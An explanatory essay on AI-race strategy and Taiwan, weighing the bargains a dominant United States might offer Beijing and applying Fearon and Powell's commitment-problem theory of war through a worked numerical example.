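# What a Dominant United States Could Offer Beijing on Taiwan, and Whether Beijing Would Believe It

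## What are the United States, China and Taiwan bargaining over?

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy of 23.3 million people, across the Taiwan Strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory but has never ruled it. The United States has no embassy in Taiwan and no treaty obliging it to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan arms and has long left open whether it would fight to defend it.

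Some of the writers and officials who argue that the United States should reach advanced artificial intelligence (AI) well before China expect Washington to negotiate with Beijing afterwards from a position of strength. Taiwan would almost certainly come up, since few disputes between the two countries are likelier to end in war. The offers Washington could make, and whether Beijing would believe them, depend on what the governments involved already claim and have promised.

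### Two governments since 1949

The Qing Empire, which ruled China until 1911, took Taiwan in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. When Japan lost the Second World War, the Republic of China, the state that had replaced the Qing on the mainland, took over the island. In 1949, after a civil war, the victorious Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and the defeated government of the Republic of China, under the Kuomintang or Nationalist Party (KMT), retreated to Taiwan, where it remains. Taiwan's official name is still "Republic of China".

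The United States did not at first intend to protect Taiwan. In January 1950, President Harry Truman indicated that it would not stop the People's Republic from taking the island, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025). In June, five months later, war broke out in Korea and Truman reversed his position, to Beijing's disadvantage, by ordering the US Navy's Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack on Taiwan. Washington and Taipei signed a mutual defence treaty in 1954.

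Beijing's claim has changed little. Its one-China principle holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is the only legal government of the whole. Beijing therefore regards Taiwan as a domestic matter and American weapons on the island as foreign interference in an unfinished civil war. Chinese officials accuse the United States of using Taiwan as a "pawn" to "contain" China, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a briefing on the island's defence. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it would put relations "in great jeopardy", according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com.

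Xi keeps to what the Congressional Research Service describes as longstanding policy. Beijing says it wants "peaceful reunification" but refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. After unification, it proposes "one country, two systems", the model it applied to Hong Kong, under which a territory keeps some of its own institutions under Chinese sovereignty.

The result is the status quo, in which Taiwan governs itself without formal independence and Beijing claims the island but does not rule it. Neither Beijing nor Taipei regards this as a settlement, but it has lasted because each has so far preferred it to the risks of trying to end it.

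### What Taiwan's parties and voters want

The KMT ruled Taiwan under martial law until 1987. The island held its first direct parliamentary election in 1992 and its first direct presidential election in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed three times between the KMT and its main rival, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Taiwan therefore now has an electorate with its own view of any deal between Washington and Beijing.

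President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, in office since May 2024, holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign country. His central formula, adopted from his predecessor Tsai Ing-wen, is that the Republic of China and the People's Republic "are not subordinate to each other". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2025), this suggests that they are two separate countries. Because this view makes a declaration of independence unnecessary, the DPP can hold it without changing the status quo. Beijing still treats the position as separatism.

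The KMT wants to lower tension through engagement with Beijing, and its chair, Cheng Li-wun, visited Beijing in April 2026 and the United States in June, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). The party remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland, but that is not the kind of unification the Communist Party wants. The smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) presents itself as a centrist alternative. Together, the KMT and TPP control the legislature, which in May 2026 approved $25 billion of the $40 billion that Lai's government had sought for a special defence budget.

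Local elections on 28 November 2026 left the two big parties nearly even. *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (Wu, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the KMT won 11 of 22 cities and counties and the DPP won 10. The KMT had won 14 four years earlier. *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) judges that the DPP is in a stronger position for the January 2028 presidential race. However, the elections were mostly about local issues, so the results are weak evidence of what people think about China.

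In a poll for the Mainland Affairs Council, the Taiwanese government's office for relations with China, 83.6% of respondents favoured keeping the status quo in a broad sense and 81.2% opposed "one country, two systems", according to Focus Taiwan's *70% in Taiwan view Chinese coast guard patrols as 'ill will'* (2026). In a later poll in the same series, those figures were 86.4% and 83.2%, and 86.2% of respondents said that Taiwan's 23 million people should decide its future, according to SETN's Taiwanese news report *陸委會最新民調*.

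These numbers need some care because a DPP government commissioned the polls, and the "broad" status quo includes people who favour keeping things as they are for now and moving towards independence or unification later. Views on talking to Beijing may also be softening. Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reports that 58.0% rejected the one-China principle as a precondition for political negotiations in a June 2026 poll from a foundation of cross-strait specialists, compared with 72.4% to 76.9% in earlier surveys. But accepting Beijing's precondition for talks does not mean accepting its rule, and opposition to "one country, two systems" has stayed above 80%.

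### What Washington has committed itself to

For three decades after 1949, the United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. President Richard Nixon began to change this because he wanted Beijing as a partner against the Soviet Union. His visit in February 1972 produced the *Shanghai Communique* (1972), available from the American Institute in Taiwan, which does the work of a US embassy in Taipei. The two governments stated their positions on Taiwan separately, so that neither had to sign the other's. Beijing called Taiwan "a province of China". The United States wrote that it "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" believe in one China that includes Taiwan, and "does not challenge that position". It also reaffirmed its interest in "a peaceful settlement of the Taiwan question by the Chinese themselves".

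In 1972 that fairly described the position of the two governments, which both claimed to rule one China. Nobody had asked Taiwan's people, who were living under martial law, whether they agreed.

The second communiqué, released in December 1978, took effect on 1 January 1979 and moved US recognition from Taipei to Beijing. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *Normalization Communique* (1979), the United States "recognizes" the People's Republic as "the sole legal Government of China" and "acknowledges the Chinese position that there is but one China" and that Taiwan is part of it. The difference in verbs is deliberate, since to acknowledge Beijing's claim is only to take note of it. President Jimmy Carter's administration announced at the same time that it would end the defence treaty with Taipei and withdraw the remaining American troops, so this time an American reversal hurt Taiwan.

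Both communiqués also contain a statement that neither side "is prepared to negotiate on behalf of any third party". This is hard to reconcile with any grand bargain over Taiwan, though Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a third party.

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979 because it thought the Carter administration had left the island exposed. The act's policy section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, ties diplomatic relations with Beijing to "the expectation that the future of Taiwan will be determined by peaceful means". Any attempt to determine it by other means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be "of grave concern to the United States". The United States must supply Taiwan with the arms it needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" and maintain its own capacity to "resist any resort to force or other forms of coercion"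 against the island.

Maintaining the capacity to resist does not commit the United States to using it. Under the U.S. Code, the President must inform Congress if a threat arises, and the two "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action". That action could range from a letter of protest to war.

US presidents have mostly chosen not to say whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* traces this practice, called strategic ambiguity, back decades. Supporters usually argue that it restrains both sides, because Beijing has to plan for American intervention and Taipei cannot count on rescue if it provokes a war by declaring independence. The Brookings Institution's *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* calls for a clearer commitment, on the grounds that Washington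 adopted the practice when relations with China seemed to be improving and that the two countries are now hostile rivals.

Together these documents make up most of the US one-China policy, which recognises Beijing as China's government and acknowledges, without endorsing, its claim to Taiwan. The rest consists of a third communiqué in 1982, mainly about arms sales, and the Six Assurances that President Ronald Reagan gave Taipei the same year. The policy is easy to confuse with Beijing's one-China principle, under which Taiwan's status is settled and American arms sales to the island violate Chinese sovereignty. The US policy takes no position on who is sovereign over Taiwan, so it does not treat those sales as a violation. A US president who promised to "respect one China" would therefore be conceding a lot to Beijing or almost nothing, depending on whether he meant the principle or the policy.

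Beijing asserts that every country with which it has diplomatic relations accepted its one-China principle, while Congress has passed a law urging the United States and European countries to stress publicly that their own policies differ from it. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". A Shanghai scholar quoted in Xinhua's *One-China principle unshakable, DPP's "Taiwan independence" attempts doomed to fail* (2026) pointed out that Trump had never before said so publicly at a meeting of the two leaders. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to make the most of the remark, but its attention to a single sentence suggests how closely Beijing reads American wording.

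### An American lead in AI, and promises made from strength

Taiwan matters to the AI race as well as to the older dispute. The island makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its largest chipmaker, TSMC, supplies Nvidia, whose processors train and run many of the leading AI models. In the most extreme of the five scenarios it modelled, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US–China conflict over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output.

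The hypothetical bargain starts from a United States that has, or is about to have, an AI lead large enough to change the military balance, meaning how well each side would do if they fought. An AI lead is an advantage over a rival in AI capability, measured in time or in what the systems can do. Many leads would not change the military balance. For example, American companies could be a year ahead in writing software without altering how a battle in the Taiwan Strait would go. The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is power so great that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on rivals and keep doing so.

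A state in that position could threaten a great deal, but it might find it harder to make promises that others believe. A landlord might tell a tenant, "Put in a new kitchen at your own expense, and I won't raise the rent." This is an assurance, a promise not to harm or press further someone who complies. The landlord may mean it, but once the kitchen is in, the flat is worth more, the tenant cannot take the kitchen away, and the landlord has a new reason to raise the rent. A careful tenant will want a signed five-year lease first, because a court will enforce it. The lease turns the assurance into a credible commitment, a promise that others believe will be kept.

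Washington would assure Beijing that if China left Taiwan alone and accepted that the United States was ahead, the United States would not use its strength to make the island independent or to press China on other issues. Beijing would have to judge what an American government would want some years later, when the United States was stronger still, and no court above the two states could hold Washington to its promise.

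Few published proposals spell out terms on Taiwan, so the terms discussed here are partly reconstructed from more general proposals. They fall into three kinds: a guarantee of the status quo, a limit on arms sales to Taiwan, and a share in the benefits of AI. Any of these could fail, either because Beijing has little use for it or because Beijing doubts that Washington would continue to honor it.

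## What settlements do advocates of a US lead in AI propose?

Advocates of a US lead have written much more about how to win the race than about what to offer China afterwards. The best-known proposals, from 2024, would give Beijing a share in the benefits of AI. One also includes a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but none sets out what would happen to Taiwan.

### Aschenbrenner's deal for a rival that has lost

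In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, could arrive by about 2027, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would follow. He thought the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage that could overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a year or two might be enough.

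Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States, leading an alliance of democracies, make an offer to China and other adversaries "when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". Washington would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know they had lost, and he wants the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack on the Western AI effort.

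Taiwan is not among the proposed terms. Aschenbrenner discusses the island instead as a place where the AI race could turn into a war, noting that forecasts for AGI and a Chinese invasion both point to about 2027.

An American promise not to interfere in China's affairs would be ambiguous, because Beijing counts Taiwan as one of those affairs. By Beijing's reading, the promise would end American arms sales to Taiwan and leave the island to face China alone. Washington would more likely mean that it would not try to bring down the Communist Party, in which case the promise would not apply to Taiwan. The two governments could sign the same sentence and mean different things by it, as they already do with "one China".

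### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a different plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority (what he calls the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the carrot). Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

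China would be the last to join. The coalition would win over more and more countries until its "worst adversaries" were isolated and found it better to take the same bargain, which is to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei does not define competing. He might want a government only to halt its most advanced AI projects, or also to stop building up its armed forces.

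The other countries in the coalition would support a strategy "to promote democracy", and Amodei hopes that AI will help dissidents get round censorship and help democracies win an "information war". These aims are nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's noninterference. China's leaders would have little reason to value a guarantee on Taiwan from a coalition that also hoped to see them replaced.

Amodei's passage on peace and governance does not mention Taiwan, but Anders Corr, the publisher of the *Journal of Political Risk*, added it in his article *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr 2025). Corr describes an offer of AI-enhanced civilian goods and services if Beijing stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. He does not say whether aggression includes the military flights and coast guard patrols China already conducts near Taiwan, or only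 a blockade or an invasion. The article's title also suggests that Beijing might refuse because the plan is meant to democratize China.

Amodei was more specific about the benefits in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He said Chinese users could rent American models kept on American-controlled servers and use them to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently. The developer would block requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. In the long run, Amodei wanted every country to have all the uses of AI under some form of international governance. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, and he doubted that crushing them would work.

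### Defensive AI in return for leaving the lead alone

Justen proposes a narrower trade in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. The United States would give its competitors AI systems built for particular defensive purposes, such as protection against biological weapons or cyberattacks. In return, they would commit to stop certain kinds of high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for example by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

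Washington would make this offer while the race is still under way, to secure a lead wide enough for American developers to slow down and work on safety. Justen also lists promises Washington could make about its own conduct, such as a pledge not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities or guarantees about how it would treat the leaders of a rival's ruling party.

Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up its most advanced AI projects, since the United States could break the agreement and keep the technology. Washington might also have to share power, perhaps by giving China a veto over some uses of the most capable American systems, which would be a much larger concession than access to medicines.

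Justen suggests that the United States offer more protection and money to important places in the AI supply chain, giving Taiwan as the example, in return for secure supplies and tighter export controls on competitors. Beijing would see this as a provocation. An administration that carried out the whole proposal would be strengthening its ties to Taiwan while asking China to trust its restraint.

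### What has changed since 2024

Aschenbrenner has forecast technology better than politics. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay with events up to May 2026 and found good support for most of its predictions about computing and energy. But the democracies had formed no coalition, the American laboratories had not merged into a national project, and export controls had loosened. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its H200, an advanced AI processor, subject to a 25% levy on the revenue. An American lead would let Washington trade access to chips, among other things, but it had already begun selling that access.

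Amodei's later writing gives more attention to holding China back than to making it an offer. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists five defences against governments that would use AI to repress their people or conquer others, none of which is an offer to Beijing. The first is refusing to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and others include arming democracies with AI and building an international taboo against its worst abuses. The essay describes Taiwan as a democracy under cyberattack whose defence is an "especially high priority". Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which no Chinese leader would accept as noninterference.

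In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He expected authoritarian countries to carry on and saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He proposed instead denying them chips for a few years and using the time gained to build AI more carefully.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. A few days earlier, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, soon agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Huamani and Chan (2026),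 in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the obstacles to a slowdown include global competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump, whose White House does not want to lose its edge over China.

The appeal changes what Beijing can offer. In the 2024 plans, it had little to offer except its surrender. But if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the American lead shrinks. Washington would then have reason to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint now, while the race is still open.

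Some strategists no longer plan around winning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping its options open.

### The case for getting ahead first

An AI lead would give Washington something to trade. If Chinese laboratories could build equally good systems, Beijing would offer nothing for access to American ones. With a two-year lead, American companies might have drugs or energy technology that China could not yet match. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make economies grow by 10–20% a year. An economy growing at 15% a year, the middle of that range, quadruples in a decade, while one growing at 5% gets about 63% larger. If only the United States and its partners had the faster growth, a share in it could be worth more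 to Beijing than any trade concession on offer today.

The lead would also give Beijing more to lose by refusing. At present Beijing can turn down an American offer on Taiwan, keep strengthening its armed forces and hope for better terms in ten years. If its leaders expected to be weaker by then, the status quo might look attractive. Taiwan would not become formally independent, China would get the medicines and the growth, and the party would avoid a war it expected to lose.

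A large lead in AI also makes it easier for a country to be generous, because what it shares is less likely to help a rival overtake it. The United States could let Chinese hospitals use its models, for example, and still be ahead the following year. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the lead would allow the United States to make "more magnanimous decisions". The same reasoning could extend to Taiwan, although Amodei does not apply it there. If the United States were sure it could protect the island, it might be willing to send it fewer weapons or speak out more firmly against independence.

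Aschenbrenner also argues against negotiating earlier. He thinks that in a close race, where a few months could settle the outcome, each side would be too tempted to sign a treaty and then start a secret crash programme. In his view, arms control worked better in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could overturn the balance by cheating.

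Much of this depends on how long the lead lasts. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible, and in his 2026 essay he allows for a delay of only a few years before China makes its own advanced chips. A settlement on Taiwan would have to hold for decades, but Beijing could wait until it had caught up, or sign and then reopen the question. Amodei also fears that a lead might keep growing, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Beijing could not then count on catching up, but little would oblige Washington to go on sharing. Justen concedes that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its commitments with almost no consequences. He calls the problem formidable and leaves it unsolved.

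### Critics of the race, and the replies to them

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks nobody would be left to make the offer. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the entente a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if either country builds AI that people cannot control, both lose everything. He also argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

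Tegmark would have each country develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help people achieve specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it out of self-interest, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could show with quantitative evidence that it was safe. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. This plan has an advantage for relations with Beijing because a weaker China would never have to rely on the goodwill of a dominant United States.

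Advocates of a US lead accept much of what Tegmark says about the danger but draw the opposite conclusion. Amodei argued on ChinaTalk that if two countries were level, both would have every reason to keep going, whereas a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe. One reader who replied to Tegmark thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. People who fear authoritarian rule more will tend to favour the race.

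The events of September 2026 support Tegmark's view of how large the danger is, since the heads of the companies in the race now say that it is moving too fast. They lend less support to his alternative, because an agreement among American companies to slow down would not bind anyone in China, and the advocates' doubts about enforcement remain.

Mark Brakel was director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, when he published *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). Taking Aschenbrenner's argument as given, he warns that China and Russia would probably attack first if they believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. He would rather see the United States and China cooperate on AI safety while they go on disagreeing about Taiwan. He found some encouragement in the fact that Xi had written in praise of Andrew Yao in June 2024. Yao is a prominent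 Chinese computer scientist who has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity.

Aschenbrenner's deal is meant in part to prevent such an attack. But he would offer it once an American victory was clear, and Beijing would become afraid earlier, while it could still act to prevent that victory. Aschenbrenner himself expected strong incentives to disable a rival's data centres before that rival gained a permanent lead. This is probably the strongest objection to the 2024 plans, and an advocate could answer it only by offering the terms much sooner, when Washington would have less to bargain with.

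*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disputes his premise that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon and make its home country untouchable. It recommends that rival nations share the benefits of the most capable systems and even some power over them. If the paper is right, the United States could lead in AI and still be unable to dictate anything about Taiwan, so it would have to offer real concessions in exchange for Chinese restraint.

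Aschenbrenner answers the military point with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years allowed the American-led coalition to defeat one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks a short lead in superintelligence could open a similar gap. On sharing power, Amodei told ChinaTalk that giving China a powerful model outright would give it the military capabilities along with the benefits, so he would rent out selected uses instead. Renting may be prudent, but it does not answer Justen's doubt about whether benefits alone would be enough, because Washington could switch off a rented model at any time.

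### Possible terms on Taiwan

Applying these offers to Taiwan requires details that the proposals leave out. The table labels a term "reconstruction" if it applies a general offer to Taiwan and the writer who made the offer has not endorsed that use. The limit on arms sales has the weakest basis, since none of the proposals mentions one and Amodei has recently written in favour of a stronger defence of the island.

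| General offer | Possible term on Taiwan | What Washington would get | Origin of the Taiwan term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference (Aschenbrenner) | The United States guarantees the status quo and promises not to use its AI lead to make Taiwan independent | China renounces force and accepts the US lead | Reconstruction |
| Noninterference as Beijing might read it (Aschenbrenner) | The United States limits arms sales to Taiwan | China reduces the forces that threaten the island | Reconstruction |
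| Benefits for states that stop competing (Amodei) | China can rent US models for medicine and energy while the status quo lasts | China does not attack or blockade Taiwan | Reconstruction |
| AI-enhanced civilian goods and services (Corr) | China receives them only if it stops aggression against Taiwan | An end to that aggression | Corr, interpreting Amodei |
| Defensive AI for competitors (Justen) | China receives defensive systems while it leaves Taiwan and its chip factories alone | China also stops high-risk AI projects and does not steal model weights | Reconstruction |
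| Protection for the AI supply chain (Justen) | Taiwan, not China, receives more US protection | Secure chip supplies and tighter export controls | Justen |

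## Why can a shift in power make a promise hard to believe?

Beijing might reject an offer from Washington even if it liked every term, because the terms would have to hold for decades and the United States might be growing stronger throughout. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war, and in their account it can arise even when neither government is dishonest, greedy or badly informed.

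In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight when a peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce. Suppose two states dispute a territory. Each has an even chance of winning it, and each would suffer losses worth a fifth of the territory in a war. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the territory to each side, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that, such as an equal split or 65% for one and 35% for the other. Fearon proved that such bargains exist under very broad conditions.

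One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot convincingly reveal. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. If the Japanese had told the Russians how good their army was, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

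His other answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Better intelligence does not solve this, because the two sides may already understand each other perfectly.

Sovereignty over Taiwan can seem impossible to divide, since Beijing either has it or does not. Fearon doubted that many disputes were truly indivisible, because governments can usually add concessions on other issues, take turns or even draw lots. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over seemingly indivisible things are commitment problems too. Two states might both prefer drawing lots for an island to fighting over it, but nothing would make the loser hand it over. Lin (2022), in *"One China" and the Cross-Taiwan Strait Commitment Problem*, thinks the Taiwan dispute has become a commitment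 problem. Until 1991, Taipei and Beijing both claimed to represent the whole of China. Since Taipei gave up that claim, Lin argues, each has mainly feared that any concession would strengthen the other's position in later negotiations.

### Fearing the peace

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. He reasons that war will still harm the rising state then, so it will prefer to get what it wants by bargaining. On the usual account, the declining state attacks because it expects the rising one to attack it eventually.

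Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, which Austrian leaders thought might break up their multinational empire. Russia had reason to promise restraint if that would stop Germany and Austria from attacking. But Fearon argues that the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to adopt one. He claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a world war, not that it caused the war by itself.

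An American AI lead would put the United States in Russia's position and China in Austria's. Beijing could doubt an American promise simply because a stronger United States could sell Taiwan more advanced weapons, or receive its president in Washington, at less risk than today, even if Beijing suspected no secret plan to make the island independent.

Beijing, as the declining state, has a commitment problem too. A shift in power changes how well each side would do in a war. If Beijing could bind itself to fight for Taiwan whatever the odds, such a shift would not weaken its bargaining position, and it would not need to fight early. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law is a step toward binding itself in this way. Lin notes that the law sets out several loosely defined conditions for using force, including the disappearance of any prospect of peaceful unification. But if Beijing expects to lose a war,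 its threat to start one is hard to believe, even when it is written into law.

Powell showed that the same logic applies to several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Two rivals share benefits that arrive each year. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share, though fighting destroys part of the total. A rival that is weak now but expects to be strong later has to offer the stronger one enough to keep it from fighting. It can hand over all of this year's benefits, but nobody would believe a promise to keep less in later years than it could then win by fighting. If this year's benefits plus the most it can credibly promise for later years are worth less than the stronger rival could win by fighting now, the stronger rival fights.

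Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the surplus, which is everything the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. A state that gains strength slowly has time to make many concessions along the way, while one that gains it quickly has little time to make them and will soon have reason to stop.

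### A worked example

The following figures are invented for illustration. Everything that China and the United States dispute about Taiwan is worth 1 to Beijing. Of that value, 0.1 comes from the present period, before an American AI lead changes the military balance, and 0.9 comes from the future. China's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.3 later. A war now would do China harm equal to 0.2, and a later war would do it harm equal to the same proportion of what was then at stake.

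If Beijing fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

If Beijing waits, it can get at most 0.1 in the present period, and only if Washington concedes everything. After that Washington is stronger and knows that Beijing could get only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of the future by fighting, so it has no need to offer more. Waiting therefore gives Beijing at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than the 0.3 it would get by fighting now. Beijing fights, although a lasting equal split would have given it 0.5 and spared both countries a war.

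Fearon's general formula gives the same answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ the weight placed on the future, and c the declining state's cost of war as a share of the prize. The declining state fights if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ). In this example, Washington's chances are 0.5 now and 0.7 later, δ is 0.9, and c is 0.2. Beijing therefore fights, because 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 is greater than 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

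Suppose Washington also promises Beijing 0.3 of the future. If Washington keeps the promise, Beijing gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is better than war. If Washington breaks it, Beijing is back to 0.19. Waiting is better than war only if Beijing thinks Washington is at least 61% likely to keep the promise.

That figure assumes that Washington concedes everything in the present period, which no American government would do. If Beijing got only the same 0.3 share in the present as it was promised for the future, its total from a kept promise would be 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.3, exactly what it could get by fighting, so it would have to be certain that Washington would keep the promise. A larger promise would lower the confidence Beijing needs. If Washington conceded everything in the present and promised a half share in the future, Beijing would need to be only about 31% confident. But Washington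 would also gain more by breaking the larger promise, so Beijing's confidence would probably fall.

The table shows that small changes in the assumptions can restore peace. In each row, Washington concedes everything in the present period and takes all it can afterwards.

| Assumptions | Fighting now | Waiting | Better for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.30 | 0.19 | Fighting |
| China's later chance of winning is 0.45, not 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Waiting |
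| War costs China 0.4, not 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No gain from fighting |
| The shift comes later, so the present period counts 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Waiting |

With the other figures unchanged, Beijing would tolerate a fall in its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to about 0.42. If its losses from war would exceed 0.4, waiting is better than fighting however far that chance falls, because the concessions in the present period are already worth more to it than a war.

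The real losses from a war could be well above that level. The policy brief *The War in Iran and Cross-Strait Stability* (Yoder, 2026) cites estimates that sanctions after an invasion would reduce China's annual output by 15–51% while they lasted. The losses from a nuclear exchange would exceed Taiwan's value to anyone. However, losses in the model are relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over, and an American lead could increase that value. If China's leaders thought a dominant United States would go on to threaten the Communist Party's rule, the losses from a war over Taiwan might seem small by comparison.

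The example also follows Fearon in letting the stronger state set the terms, which is a harsh assumption about Washington. Powell's condition is more demanding, because war must follow even if the stronger state keeps only what fighting would be worth to it. Suppose the United States would also lose 0.2 by fighting. A later war would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 of the future to Washington, so it could leave Beijing the other 0.5 and do no worse than by fighting. Beijing would then have 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and no reason to go to war. Peace is therefore possible with the original figures, but it depends on Washington taking less than it could.

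A decisive strategic advantage could remove even that possibility. If China's later chance of winning fell to zero, a war would be worth 0.8 of the future to Washington, and the most it could credibly promise to leave Beijing would be 0.2. Beijing's total would be 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, below the 0.3 it could get by fighting now. The margin is thin and depends on the invented figures, but the example shows why a promise from a state with a modest lead may be worth more than one from a state that expects to dominate. In a 2025 essay, Fearon took up the separate question of whether AI could shift power that far.

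### Before the lead and after it

If the United States made an offer before its lead matured, China would still have a reasonable chance of winning a war. This is the dangerous period in the example. Advocates of a US lead argue that a China expecting to decline would settle for the status quo. That expectation would probably make China want a settlement more, but it would also make China doubt that the settlement would last.

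Yoder argues that China is unlikely to attack Taiwan at present because its leaders believe time is on their side and that they can hope to win without fighting. He thinks the American war with Iran in 2026 strengthened that belief by using up munitions and drawing forces away from the Pacific. He concludes that the greatest threat to stability in the Taiwan Strait is rising American strength, which could persuade Beijing that time was running out and that it had to act before the island moved towards formal independence. Bai and Yoder warn that planned upgrades to American forces could have this effect, particularly if Beijing took accompanying shows of resolve as support for independence. They recommend that Washington upgrade its forces in moderation and reassure Beijing that unification remains possible.

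Yoder writes about missiles and bases, but an AI lead that changed the military balance would raise the same fear, perhaps faster. A government racing to build AI could also hardly limit itself to moderate upgrades.

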